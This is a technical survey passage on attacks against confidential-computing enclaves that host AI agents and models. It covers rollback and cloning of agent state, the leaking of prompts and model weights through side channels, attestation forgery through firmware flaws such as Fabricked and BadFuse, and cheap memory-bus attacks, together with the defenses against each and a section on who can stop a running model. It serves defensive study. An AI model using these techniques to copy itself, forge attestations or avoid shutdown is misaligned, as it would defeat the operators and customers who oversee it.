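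In a rollback, the host stops the enclave and supplies an older file when it restarts. Suppose the enclave's program *F* computes each answer from its stored state *s* and its inputs *x*:

answer = *F*(*s*, *x*).

The host keeps a copy of state *s*₁ while the enclave moves on to *s*₂. After a restart, the host supplies *s*₁ and the same inputs *x* as before, so *F* gives the same answer. Adding a check to the program doesn't help, because the check would also work from *s*₁ and *x* and would pass again. Fresh random numbers would differ, but they contain no information about which saved state is newest. A reliable clock would show that time had passed, but it would show the same after a power cut. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that a restarting program cannot distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash. To tell them apart, the program needs information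 from somewhere the host cannot reset.

For example, an agent in an enclave may have a spending limit of $1,000:

1. The agent's sealed file records that it has spent $0. The host copies the file.
2. The agent pays an invoice for $900 and seals a new file that records the payment. It would now refuse a second invoice for $900.
3. The host cuts the power, puts the old file back and restarts the enclave.
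4. The agent opens the file, finds that it has spent $0, and pays the second invoice.

The agent has now spent $1,800, and each further restart lets it spend another $900. The host has not decrypted anything, and the enclave's attestation is still valid. The attack would fail if the bank enforced the limit using its own records, which the host cannot roll back.

Rollback also defeats limits on guessing. Chu and colleagues describe a program that blocks an account after 10 attempts at a PIN. An attacker who restores the old count after every 10 attempts could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs with about 1,000 restarts. The messaging service Signal, which lets users recover their keys from an enclave by entering a PIN, built its own protection against this.

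### What restored agents do

Developers increasingly offer rollback as a convenience. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save an agent's working environment, restore it or start a new branch from it. *L3M* (2026) describes one that can rewind an agent to an earlier turn but cannot undo a web request the agent has already sent. Experiments on ordinary agent software running without enclaves show that rollback can cause problems.

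Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent make a payment through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a point just before the payment. It paid again in all 10 trials, while none of 10 runs without a restore produced a double payment. The bank was supposed to recognize repeated requests by their reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number each time. The researchers also restored an agent to a point when it still held a manager's single-use approval, and it reused the approval successfully in both attempts. When the approval server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

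Saving the agent's state at a different moment does not solve the problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action, such as a payment, and the record of it. When the software recorded the action afterwards, a restored agent could repeat it, and recovery failed in 90 workflows. When the software recorded it beforehand, the agent could skip an action it had never taken, and recovery failed in 93.

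Wu and colleagues also tested a service that saves an agent's files and memory together, much like a snapshot of a whole virtual machine. In 347 runs, they found no inconsistency among the restored parts. But in 55 of those runs, something the agent relied on outside the snapshot had changed since it was taken.

A dishonest host can also exploit randomness in an agent's decisions by repeatedly restoring the agent to a saved state and rerunning it until it makes the decision the host wants. If an agent approves a suspicious transfer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one approval in 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

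### Two copies at once

A host can get the same result before the agent spends anything by starting two enclaves from the file that records $0 spent. Each can then pay $900. Each copy has a consistent history, and nothing in its own state or inputs reveals the other. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant in which the host sends updates to one copy and questions to the other, so users get outdated answers.

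The host can run a copied file without reading it, because a genuine enclave will decrypt the file for its own use. Briongos, Karame and colleagues explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that two SGX enclaves with the same program on the same machine get the same sealing key, so either can open the other's files. Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism to tell the two enclaves apart.

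Copying a running enclave's memory is much harder. SGX does not let the host assign an encrypted page to a different enclave. On AMD's chips, even two guests started from identical images have different memory keys, so one guest's key cannot decrypt the other's memory.

Model weights can be easier to clone than sealed files, since they are not necessarily tied to one machine. If a key store releases the decryption key to any enclave with an approved measurement, an operator could start ten working copies on ten machines. The key store could withhold the key from other enclaves while the first is running, but it would then need a reliable way to detect that the first had stopped, or a crash would lock out the customer.

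Briongos and colleagues analyzed 72 SGX applications, mostly from their design documents, and judged 14 vulnerable to cloning. Three of these used counters that protected them against rollback. Seven others kept no sealed state, so a host had nothing to roll back but could still run two copies. Databases were the most vulnerable group, with 9 of 14 vulnerable, because a host could show two users different versions of the same data. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable, but this offers little reassurance about agents, whose changing records make them more like databases.

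### Counters and recorded histories

One remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only go up. When the agent spends $900, the enclave raises the counter from 7 to 8 and writes 8 into the new sealed file. If the host later supplies the old file, the 7 in that file doesn't match the counter's 8, so the enclave refuses to continue.

Hardware counters are slow and wear out. Matetic and colleagues found that SGX's counters failed after about 1.05 million writes, so an enclave that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear it out in three days. They also found that removing a battery from the motherboard deleted the counters. Briongos and colleagues say that cloud customers cannot use hardware counters with SGX.

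A counter can also cause harm if the machine crashes. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes a machine that fails after raising the counter but before saving the new file. No file will ever match the counter again, so the enclave will not run, even though nobody attacked it.

Their own system avoids this by storing a summary of the enclave's history in a security chip instead:

new summary = hash(old summary, request).

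The host saves each request to disk before the enclave processes it. After a crash, the enclave accepts the same request again but not a different one. Repeating it is harmless if the program is deterministic, meaning the same state and request always give the same result. Parno and colleagues supported the design with a machine-checked proof of 5,816 steps. A faster version writes to the chip's permanent memory only twice per startup, but it needs backup power.

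Language models don't fit this assumption well. Memoir can make random choices repeatable by storing the random number generator's seed. But Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in GPU calculations can change a model's output even when its settings are meant to remove randomness. Developers could instead save the model's chosen action before the agent carries it out, and have a restarted agent reuse it.

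Counters can also help prevent cloning if the enclave checks and raises them at startup. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system that starts only if its saved version number matches the counter, and then raises the counter before accepting any requests. A second copy started from the same file exits because the numbers no longer match. The system later updates the saved number to match the counter so that it can restart. This design needs few counter updates, but a crash would presumably leave the two numbers unequal.

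### Keeping the record on other machines

Matetic and colleagues proposed that enclaves on several machines store one another's counters. A restarted enclave asks the group for its latest number before accepting a file. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines, or four if *f* and *u* are both 1. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat the scheme only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. An operator that runs the whole group is in the best position to do that, so the machines should ideally belong to different operators. But the delay rises from a few milliseconds on a local network to hundreds when the machines are far apart. *Narrator* (2022) reports about 30 times as many updates per second as ROTE on a local network.

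The users' own devices can also keep the record. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) has each client store a small amount of information about its last operation. If the host restores an older state, the next client to return has a record of an operation that is missing from the enclave's history. If the host divides the clients between two copies, it must keep the two groups apart forever to avoid detection. The scheme assumes that the clients are honest and trust one another. It would work less well for an agent that handles money alone overnight, because the money could be gone before any client checked in.

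*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared service that cloud companies could offer. The service keeps a ledger that programs can add to but not delete from. Several small enclaves, called endorsers, hold the latest entry in protected memory. When a restarted program asks for its state, it sends a fresh random number, and enough endorsers must sign that number together with the latest entry, so an old signature won't work. The researchers formally verified the core protocol.

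The ledger should also stop two copies from spending the same budget, provided the agent records each payment before making it. Both copies might see that the last entry is number 7 and try to write number 8, but the ledger accepts only one. The other copy has to read the new entry before it continues. If an agent crashes after recording a payment, it would still have to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

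Most of these schemes detect a rollback but cannot undo it. Chu and colleagues' system copies disk writes to a backup machine and uses them to restore what the host removed. It works with unmodified programs and was 208 times faster than Nimble on a write-heavy test. It waits for the backup only when a program forces its data to disk, so a program that acts before doing this is unprotected.

| Scheme | Measured cost | Main assumption |
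|---|---|---|
| SGX counters, tested by Matetic and colleagues | 80 to 250 ms per increase | The hardware counter is available and the host cannot delete it |
| Memoir, by Parno and colleagues | 76 ms per request, or 59 ms with backup power | The program is deterministic |
| ROTE, by Matetic and colleagues | 1 to 2 ms per update on a local network | Nobody resets the whole group |
| *Narrator* | 3 to 8 ms per update with five machines on a local network | Enough of the other machines keep their records |
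| Collective memory, by Brandenburger and colleagues | 2% to 28% lower throughput | Clients are honest and keep returning |
| Nimble, by Angel and colleagues | Under 3.2 ms with storage in memory, 30 ms with a Microsoft cloud database | Enough endorsers keep their memory |
| Rollbaccine, by Chu and colleagues | Up to 19% in most tests, but 71% lower throughput on a mail server test | A backup survives |

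The figures come from different hardware and workloads, so they are not directly comparable. Even a 30 ms delay would hardly matter to an agent that checks the ledger once per payment, since a language model often takes seconds to decide on a payment.

### Detecting clones on the same machine

*No Forking Way* (2023) presents CloneBuster, which lets an SGX enclave check for copies of itself without outside help. The enclave fills a part of the processor's cache determined by its program, then times how long it takes to read its data back. A clone uses the same part of the cache and pushes the data out, which slows the reads. Briongos and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 0.99 out of 1, where missed clones and false alarms both lower the score. The method adds about 800 lines of code to the enclave. It cannot detect a clone on another machine, where an operator would probably run a second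 copy of a large model.

### Protecting agents in the cloud

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) applies these ideas to agents in an AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. Its system, Omega, keeps an agent's short-term memory inside the enclave and writes its long-term memory to an encrypted log on disk. Each entry includes a number from a trusted counter, so Omega can detect an old log. Omega does not protect against denial of service.

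A current log still doesn't guarantee that the agent's records match what happened outside the machine. Zheng and colleagues propose a filter between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible action. If a restored agent repeats a payment, the filter returns the earlier receipt instead of paying again. If the agent changes the recipient, the filter blocks the request until someone explicitly approves a new branch. Zheng and colleagues had not built the filter, and the language model it would use to compare requests could make mistakes. The filter's log would also need rollback protection if it were on the operator's disk.

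*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. It calls rollback the least studied operation it covers, although restoring an agent can revive revoked permissions.

### Moving a protected machine

During live migration of an enclave, the hypervisor can copy only encrypted memory, and the new machine doesn't have the key, so the chips' security components have to take part.

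On SEV-SNP, migration commands go through the AMD Secure Processor. The guest's launch policy specifies whether the guest may have a migration agent, a separate confidential virtual machine that manages migration. A customer can check this policy in the attestation report.

To move a protected machine, Intel TDX uses a small confidential virtual machine, called a Migration TD, on both the source and destination hosts. The two Migration TDs attest each other, check that the move meets the migration policy and agree on a transport key. They use that key to send a session key that encrypts the customer's memory during the move. According to Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2023), the customer must also trust the Migration TD. If it approved an unsafe destination, it could expose the entire machine.

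A move must not leave two working copies, so the original has to stop permanently once the new one starts. The move must also preserve any counters. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) warns that counters cannot prevent rollback if they stay on the old hardware. Its solution sends the old value to the new machine and adds it to the counter there. If the old counter stood at 8 and the new one starts at 0, the enclave continues from 8.

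These features add complex code to the most trusted part of the system. In a joint review of TDX that focused on live migration and two other new features, Intel and Microsoft examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three broke the core protection, by either allowing forged attestations or giving an attacker control of the TDX module.

### Who should be able to stop a model

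Enclaves do not prevent an operator from stopping a model that customers depend on. A hospital can verify that a cloud company cannot read its patient records, but it has no technical way to keep its agent running if they disagree about a bill. Better rollback detection does not help, because an enclave that detects an old file stops running. Angel and colleagues accept this limit because a provider can always refuse to run a customer's program.

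People who want every model to be stoppable see the operator's ability to halt one as a safeguard. The Next Web, in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), reported that Microsoft's chief executive compared advanced models to powerful employees who might make mistakes or be compromised. Nadella wants an authorized person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task. Enclaves allow this, because an operator can cut the power without reading the model's memory or needing the model to cooperate.

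The operator may not be the party that ought to decide whether to stop a model. It could stop a well-behaved model for commercial reasons, while a customer's safety team might have no access to the host. The operator also can't see what the model is doing inside the enclave, so it has to judge from network traffic or other people's reports.

Stopping a model also works only if no other copy is running. A customer who runs an agent on several clouds to keep it available makes it harder to shut down, both for any one operator and for anyone with a good reason to stop it. Strict limits on key release would help, because a model owner who knows which enclaves received the key also knows which machines to stop.

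## Attack experiments that need only the operator's software access

An operator that wants to read or alter a protected model, rather than stop it, has to defeat the hardware's protections. Researchers have repeatedly done this with software alone. In their experiments, the attacker has administrator rights on the host and can often replace its startup firmware, but never opens the server.

AMD and Intel designed their confidential virtual machines to withstand an attacker with the operator's software access. When an attack lets the host read or change protected memory directly, the companies generally treat it as a vulnerability and release a patch. They make an exception for side channels, in which the host infers secrets from timing, memory-access patterns and similar traces.

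Most of the experiments concern AMD's EPYC server processors. Three generations support SEV-SNP: Milan (the 7003 series, with AMD's Zen 3 design), Genoa (the 9004 series, Zen 4) and Turin (the 9005 series, Zen 5).

### Watching page faults and single-stepping

A hypervisor can temporarily withdraw a page of memory from its guest. When the guest next uses that page, the processor raises a page fault, which stops the guest and notifies the hypervisor. By withdrawing many pages and returning them one at a time, the hypervisor obtains an ordered list of the pages the guest used. The list doesn't show the pages' contents, but it reveals a secret if the program uses different pages depending on that secret. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on a neural network in an Intel SGX enclave. The attack recovered the weights of the network's first layer with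 an average error below 1%.

Single-stepping gives a more detailed record. The host sets a timer that interrupts the guest after every instruction, then checks what has changed. Intel built a countermeasure into TDX and improved it in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, which stopped all the methods known at the time. *TDXploit* shows how to predict the countermeasure's behavior and single-step guests with more than 99.99% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy without the countermeasure.

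*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used memory-access patterns to read prompts sent to a language model inside TDX. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, usually on the CPU. The tokenizer looks up each piece in a large table, so the parts of the table it reads depend on what the user wrote.

The host first finds the right pages by blocking and unblocking them using Intel's memory-management functions. It then tries to read the guest's memory directly. TDX returns a fixed pattern instead of the data, but the time this takes shows whether a particular 64-byte block is in the processor's cache, and so whether the guest has just used it. From a single recording, Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts with an average similarity of 91.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3.

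The experiments used three generations of Intel server processors, generally with fixed clock speeds to reduce noise and one virtual processor per guest. Reading prompts would probably be harder on a busy server that tokenizes many users' prompts at once.

Neither chip maker treats this as a hardware flaw. Intel's announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), says that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and outside its chips' threat model. This leaves the problem to whoever writes the inference software. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and they consider its overhead acceptable. A customer could use attestation to check that a service runs such a tokenizer, but would have to know that the choice of tokenizer matters.

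### Reading patterns in encrypted memory

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, used the repetitions that deterministic encryption leaves in the ciphertext to steal the abilities of neural networks.

The repetitions do not contain the weights themselves, which are already in memory when the network starts. They come from intermediate results, which depend on the weights only indirectly. Yuan and colleagues therefore did not try to recover each weight. They trained another neural network to turn a recording of the repetitions into new weights that do the same job:

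new weights = *D*(*E*(*s*)),

where *s* is the recording, *E* compresses it to 64 numbers, and *D* expands those numbers into a full set of weights. For training, they recorded small networks of their own, most of which had learned to distinguish two kinds of image. They adjusted *E* and *D* until the generated weights could perform the same tasks. This took about 7.5 hours on one consumer GPU. To attack a new network, they only had to know what type of input it accepts, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number. They did not need to send it any queries.

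Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, whose accuracy was mostly between 77% and 97%. On a ten-class image task, a simple generated model was right only 68% to 73% of the time. When 21 generated models voted on each answer, accuracy rose to between 91% and 94%, about the same as the original network's.

These results do not show that an operator could copy a large language model this way. The targets were image classifiers and a stock-price predictor, which are far smaller than large language models. For networks that ran entirely inside an enclave, the researchers simulated the recordings because the recording tool did not work with the firmware they needed. They used a real tool on a larger image model, but recovered only the weights of certain layers.

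AMD's ciphertext hiding prevents software from making such recordings, but Asad and colleagues warn that the side channel remains on older chips and wherever the feature is switched off.

### Malicious interrupts and corrupted caches

When an event such as incoming network data needs a response, a processor interrupts the running program and runs a part of the operating system called a handler. The hypervisor delivers interrupts to its guests, so it can also send false ones. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, that exploit this on SEV-SNP. The guest's own handler responds to an event that never happened and changes the guest's state in a way that helps the attacker. Encryption does not prevent this because software inside the guest makes the change.

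According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Heckler also affected Intel TDX. Developers have since mitigated these attacks. Shen and Qin suggest a more fundamental defense that uses AMD's privilege levels to isolate parts of the guest from each other.

Another attack uses the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the guest. These tables can contain small programs, and the launch measurement does not cover them. A hostile host could therefore run its own code inside the guest's operating system even though the guest's measurement was correct.

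CacheWarp, published in 2023, let the host roll back a running guest's latest writes to memory. A processor keeps recently written data in its cache and copies it to main memory later. AMD's chips had a faulty version of an instruction that empties the cache. The host could use this instruction to discard the guest's latest writes, so the guest continued with older values.

In one experiment, the attack corrupted a cryptographic calculation and recovered a guest's full private key within 6 seconds. It succeeded 90% of the time even without single-stepping. In another, it bypassed a login server's password check. AMD released a microcode update for Milan and fixed the flaw in Genoa. In January 2026, other researchers published StackWarp, which lets the host shift the pointer a guest's program uses to find its working data. StackWarp affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and AMD has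 also issued updates for it.

### Flawed microcode signing

Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor that determines how it carries out certain instructions. AMD can change it after selling a chip, and the chip is supposed to accept only updates that AMD has signed. Researchers at Google found that the signature check used an insecure hash, so anyone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode. This would undermine every protection that depends on the processor working as specified.

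Google reported the flaw to AMD on September 25, 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), AMD fixed it on December 17, and the two companies waited until February 3, 2025, to disclose it to give customers time to install the update. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. In April 2025, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected designs.

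Installing the new microcode fixes the vulnerability, but a customer can't see which microcode a cloud company has installed. AMD therefore also updated the firmware on some chips so that the attestation report shows whether the fix is active.

### Misrouting memory at boot

When a server sets up SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor must write the initial Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) prevented those writes from arriving.

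An interconnect inside an EPYC processor routes each request to main memory or to a device. The motherboard's startup firmware configures part of this routing, and SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted because the operator can replace it. The firmware is supposed to lock the routing settings when it finishes, but the Secure Processor did not check whether it had. The interconnect also applied its device rules before its memory rules when handling requests from the Secure Processor.

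Schlüter and colleagues left the settings unlocked and redirected the Secure Processor's writes to an address where no device responded. The Secure Processor reported a successful start, but the table in memory still contained what the hypervisor had put there. The hypervisor could then change the owner of any page.

They used this power in two ways:

- **Reading and changing memory.** Each guest has an encrypted settings page that includes a switch for debug mode. In this mode, the Secure Processor decrypts the guest's memory for the hypervisor on request. The researchers could not read the switch, but overwriting its ciphertext with other values gave a 50% chance of turning it on each time. Over 1,006 experiments, they needed 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average. The guest had already passed attestation and could not detect the change.
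- **Forging attestation.** The same page stores the guest's measurement. The researchers started a modified software image, replaced its measurement with one copied from a genuine guest, and requested a report. The Secure Processor signed the false measurement every time.

They tested only a Turin processor, the EPYC 9135, and reported the flaw in August 2025. AMD released fixes for all three generations in November and December. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (April 2026) lists some Zen 5 products as affected and rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10. That seems low for an attack that can expose all of a guest's memory in milliseconds, although the attacker does need full control of the host.

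In October 2025, AMD disclosed another flaw, separate from Fabricked, that let an administrator write to the Reverse Map Table during setup on all three generations. The server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn describes it in *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) later described a different attack through the interconnect. The hypervisor moves the addresses of a device inside the chip so that they overlap with ordinary memory, then asks the Secure Processor to write to that memory. The write reaches the device instead, with the Secure Processor's high privileges. The researchers used this to switch off a protection against access by other devices. On Genoa and Turin, the attack worked every time and took 1 to 25 milliseconds. They reported it in September 2025, and AMD acknowledged the findings. The researchers argue that AMD needs to redesign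 how the interconnect handles such requests, because individual patches may not prevent similar attacks.

### How AMD ties attestation keys to firmware versions

Patches help a remote customer only if an operator can't pretend to have installed them. In AMD's early designs, each chip signed its attestations with one fixed key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign a report that falsely listed the newest version.

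SEV-SNP instead gives each firmware version its own key. During manufacturing, AMD stores a secret 256-bit root seed in the chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. When the chip starts, permanent code called the BootROM reads the seed and hashes it repeatedly. Firmware with security version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, receives a value based on

*S*(*v*) = *H*(*H*(…*H*(root seed)…)), with *H* applied 255 − *v* times.

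The BootROM therefore gives version 5 a value hashed 250 times and version 3 a value hashed 252 times. Version 5 can calculate version 3's value by hashing its own twice more, but version 3 can't calculate version 5's because there is no known practical way to reverse the hash. The same procedure continues through the other firmware layers and the microcode, so the final signing key depends on all of their versions.

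AMD publishes a certificate for each chip and combination of versions. If a report lists version 5 but was signed with version 3's key, the signature won't match the certificate for version 5. An attacker who breaks into version 3 can therefore forge reports only for version 3 and older, which a careful verifier will reject.

All of this depends on the root seed staying secret. After the BootROM reads the seed, it blocks further reads until the next power cycle.

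### Recovering the root seed on EPYC Milan

In 2026, Shen and Qin recovered the root seed from Milan processors using only software. They needed two attacks, one to run their own code on the Secure Processor and another to extract the seed.

MilanLaunchy, the attack that runs Shen and Qin's code, exploits a mistake in how Milan checks encrypted firmware. The chip verifies AMD's signature on the encrypted file but does not check the decrypted result. Someone who changes the decryption key can therefore turn validly signed firmware into different instructions. A wrong key normally produces nonsense, so Shen and Qin searched for one that made the first instruction jump to code they had already placed in the chip's memory. An instruction has 32 bits, so the search requires about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which took a few minutes on average.

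AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021 without giving details. It responded by no longer distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raising the security version. But the BootROM is permanent, and Milan does not prevent anyone from reinstalling the old firmware, so an operator can still run MilanLaunchy. By itself, the attack yields only the key for the lowest version, so AMD's hashing scheme still works as intended.

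BadFuse defeats the scheme because AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. Code on the Secure Processor can set one bit of the seed to 1 and restart the server. If the attestation key changes, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed. If each restart took five minutes, the process would take about 21 hours. The attack overwrites the seed in the chip with ones, but the attacker has a copy by then.

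A quicker route uses an undocumented set of fuses in Milan that can replace AMD's public key with someone else's. An attacker who writes their own key there can sign firmware with security version 255. The formula for that version applies the hash zero times, so the attacker obtains the root seed itself.

With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. They no longer need an enclave. They could run an ordinary program, sign a report identifying the program as an approved enclave with the latest patches, and send the report to a lab's key store. If the key store accepts any genuine Milan chip with the right measurement, it would release the key to the weights.

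Shen and Qin demonstrated both attacks on EPYC 7413 processors. They installed the modified firmware through the server's remote-management computer, so they did not have to touch the machine. They published the code.

### AMD's response and the limits of the attack

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on January 6, 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until February 24, then extended the date to May 12 because the flaw also affected some of its workstation processors. They reported BadFuse on April 8. AMD replied on April 29 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depended on MilanLaunchy, which used a flaw that was already public.

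*MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD's May 12 notice, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. It does not mention BadFuse. The statement is accurate about modern firmware, but the operator chooses which firmware to install. The 2021 mitigation relied on old firmware being unable to obtain the keys of newer versions, and BadFuse removes that protection.

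The demonstration is limited to one generation. Genoa and Turin also check the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin did not show whether those chips protect their fuses against writing, so a similar attack might become possible if someone finds a way to run code on their Secure Processors. Each seed belongs to a single chip, but one seed is enough to deceive any verifier that accepts any chip of that generation.

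AMD can't replace a stolen seed with an update, since the seed is in the hardware. A verifier can refuse all Milan processors or accept only a list of individual chips. The list blocks attackers who use seeds from unlisted chips, but not an operator that has extracted the seed from a listed chip.

Intel has had a comparable failure on a less important product. In March 2026, researcher Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of an SGX root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. Unmitigated Risk notes that microcode updates cannot change that chip's fuses either, and that nobody has demonstrated the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

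### Consequences for confidential GPUs

These attacks all target the CPU, but a confidential GPU does not make them harmless. A host that can read the virtual machine's memory, as Fabricked allows, could presumably obtain the keys that NVIDIA's driver keeps there and read prompts and weights on their way to the GPU. TDXRay needs less access, because the tokenizer processes the prompt on the CPU before the GPU receives it.

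IBM Research and Ohio State University tested the H100's own confidential mode and did not recover any weights or prompts. Unmitigated Risk calls GPU attestation immature, partly because a verifier has to combine reports from different kinds of chip, but does not describe a specific attack on it.

### Which patches a verifier has to demand

AMD has patched most of the flaws that gave a host direct access to protected memory, often before the researchers published. But an operator can leave a patch out, and an unpatched chip still produces genuine attestations. The customer's verifier has to reject it by setting a minimum firmware version, and this minimum keeps rising. AMD's bulletins give these values for the SEV-SNP firmware:

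| Processor | Minimum after the microcode flaw | Minimum after Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 24 | 29, plus a separate flag in the report |
| Genoa | 23 | 28 |
| Turin | No such value given | 5 |

A verifier that a customer configured in February 2025 and never updated would still accept Milan and Genoa servers that are vulnerable to Fabricked. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2022 study of SGX in which vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after their flaws were disclosed. On Milan, even the correct minimum version does not protect against someone who has the chip's root seed, because they can sign any version number the verifier requires.

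The larger number of attacks on AMD is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer, because AMD has published much of its firmware, which makes its chips easier to study. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing Intel's defenses against misrouted memory but gave up because Intel has not documented how they work. They note that earlier Google reviewers found no weakness in these defenses but complained about the same lack of information.

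## Attack experiments that need physical access

A verifier can require new firmware, but an attestation report doesn't show whether someone has opened the server. The operator controls the building as well as the host's software, so it can work on its own machines for as long as it likes. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Experiments published since 2024 show that these attacks have become cheap.

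### Attacks on memory and on the security processor

Most of the recent attacks target the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its removable memory modules. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped this wiring on a computer with Intel SGX. The data was encrypted but the addresses were not, so the researchers could see which parts of memory a program used. They used this to extract confidential data from a spelling checker and from Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. Later researchers estimated that the equipment cost about $170,000.

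An attacker can also target the security processor directly. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes a fault injection attack on the AMD Secure Processor, in which the researchers disturbed the chip at a precise moment to cause an error. They could then run their own firmware on it to decrypt a guest's memory. They could also extract the keys that the chip's attestations rely on. An attacker could therefore buy an AMD processor, extract its keys and use them against virtual machines on other servers without physical access to those servers.

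Shen and Qin note that attacks on memory generally demand less of the attacker than fault injection does. Researchers published four of them in 2024 and 2025:

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Enclaves broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 of standard parts to alter a memory module | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | A custom circuit board for under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
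| WireTap (2025) | A listening device made from second-hand electronics | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | A listening device for under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Current servers use DDR5, the newer of the two memory types. None of the four attacks reads a GPU's own memory, because on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs that memory is inside the chip package instead of in a slot.

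### BadRAM

A small chip on each memory module stores the module's size, which the processor reads when the server starts. BadRAM altered this information so that a module appeared to have more memory than it did. If a 32 GB module appears to have 64 GB, the upper half doesn't exist, so a request for an address there reaches a real location in the lower half. Two addresses now lead to the same data. The processor applies its access rules to addresses, so it blocks the hypervisor from using one of them but allows the other.

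The second address gives access only to ciphertext, but the attacker can overwrite it or restore an older copy. AMD's chips also keep the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page, in unencrypted memory, so the researchers could edit the table and swap a guest's pages, which SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. They report on their website, *Rogue Memory*, that they faked attestation reports and could insert a backdoor into any virtual machine protected by SEV.

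BadRAM doesn't always require opening the server. Some manufacturers leave the information chip unlocked, so an administrator can change it with software. Malicious startup firmware could have the same effect.

Intel's TDX and the current server version of SGX resisted the attack because trusted firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. AMD released firmware that makes a similar check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. The rating assumes no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that an attacker could decrypt a guest's memory.

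### Battering RAM and WireTap

These checks run only at startup. Battering RAM defeats them with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The interposer leaves the signals unchanged while the server starts, so the checks pass. Later it alters the signals so that two addresses refer to the same memory location.

Intel says the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory on its chips, and that an attacker could also target SGX attestation keys. AMD acknowledged in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of guests. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says someone with access to the motherboard can carry it out without leaving a trace. The university names data center maintenance staff and government surveillance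 programs as possible attackers.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer to record encrypted data as it passes, without changing anything in memory. The researchers then match repeated ciphertexts to known values. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

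Both attacks needed DDR4 memory, and Intel said they were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers. Intel's newer server processors, including those with TDX, use DDR5, so an operator could still have told customers that its latest machines were safe.

### How TEE.fail recovers a signing key

That argument held for about a month, until the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5 and called it TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts, and that the earlier figure of $170,000 was a vast overestimate. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version fits into a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes. An operator working on its own servers would not need to hide the equipment.

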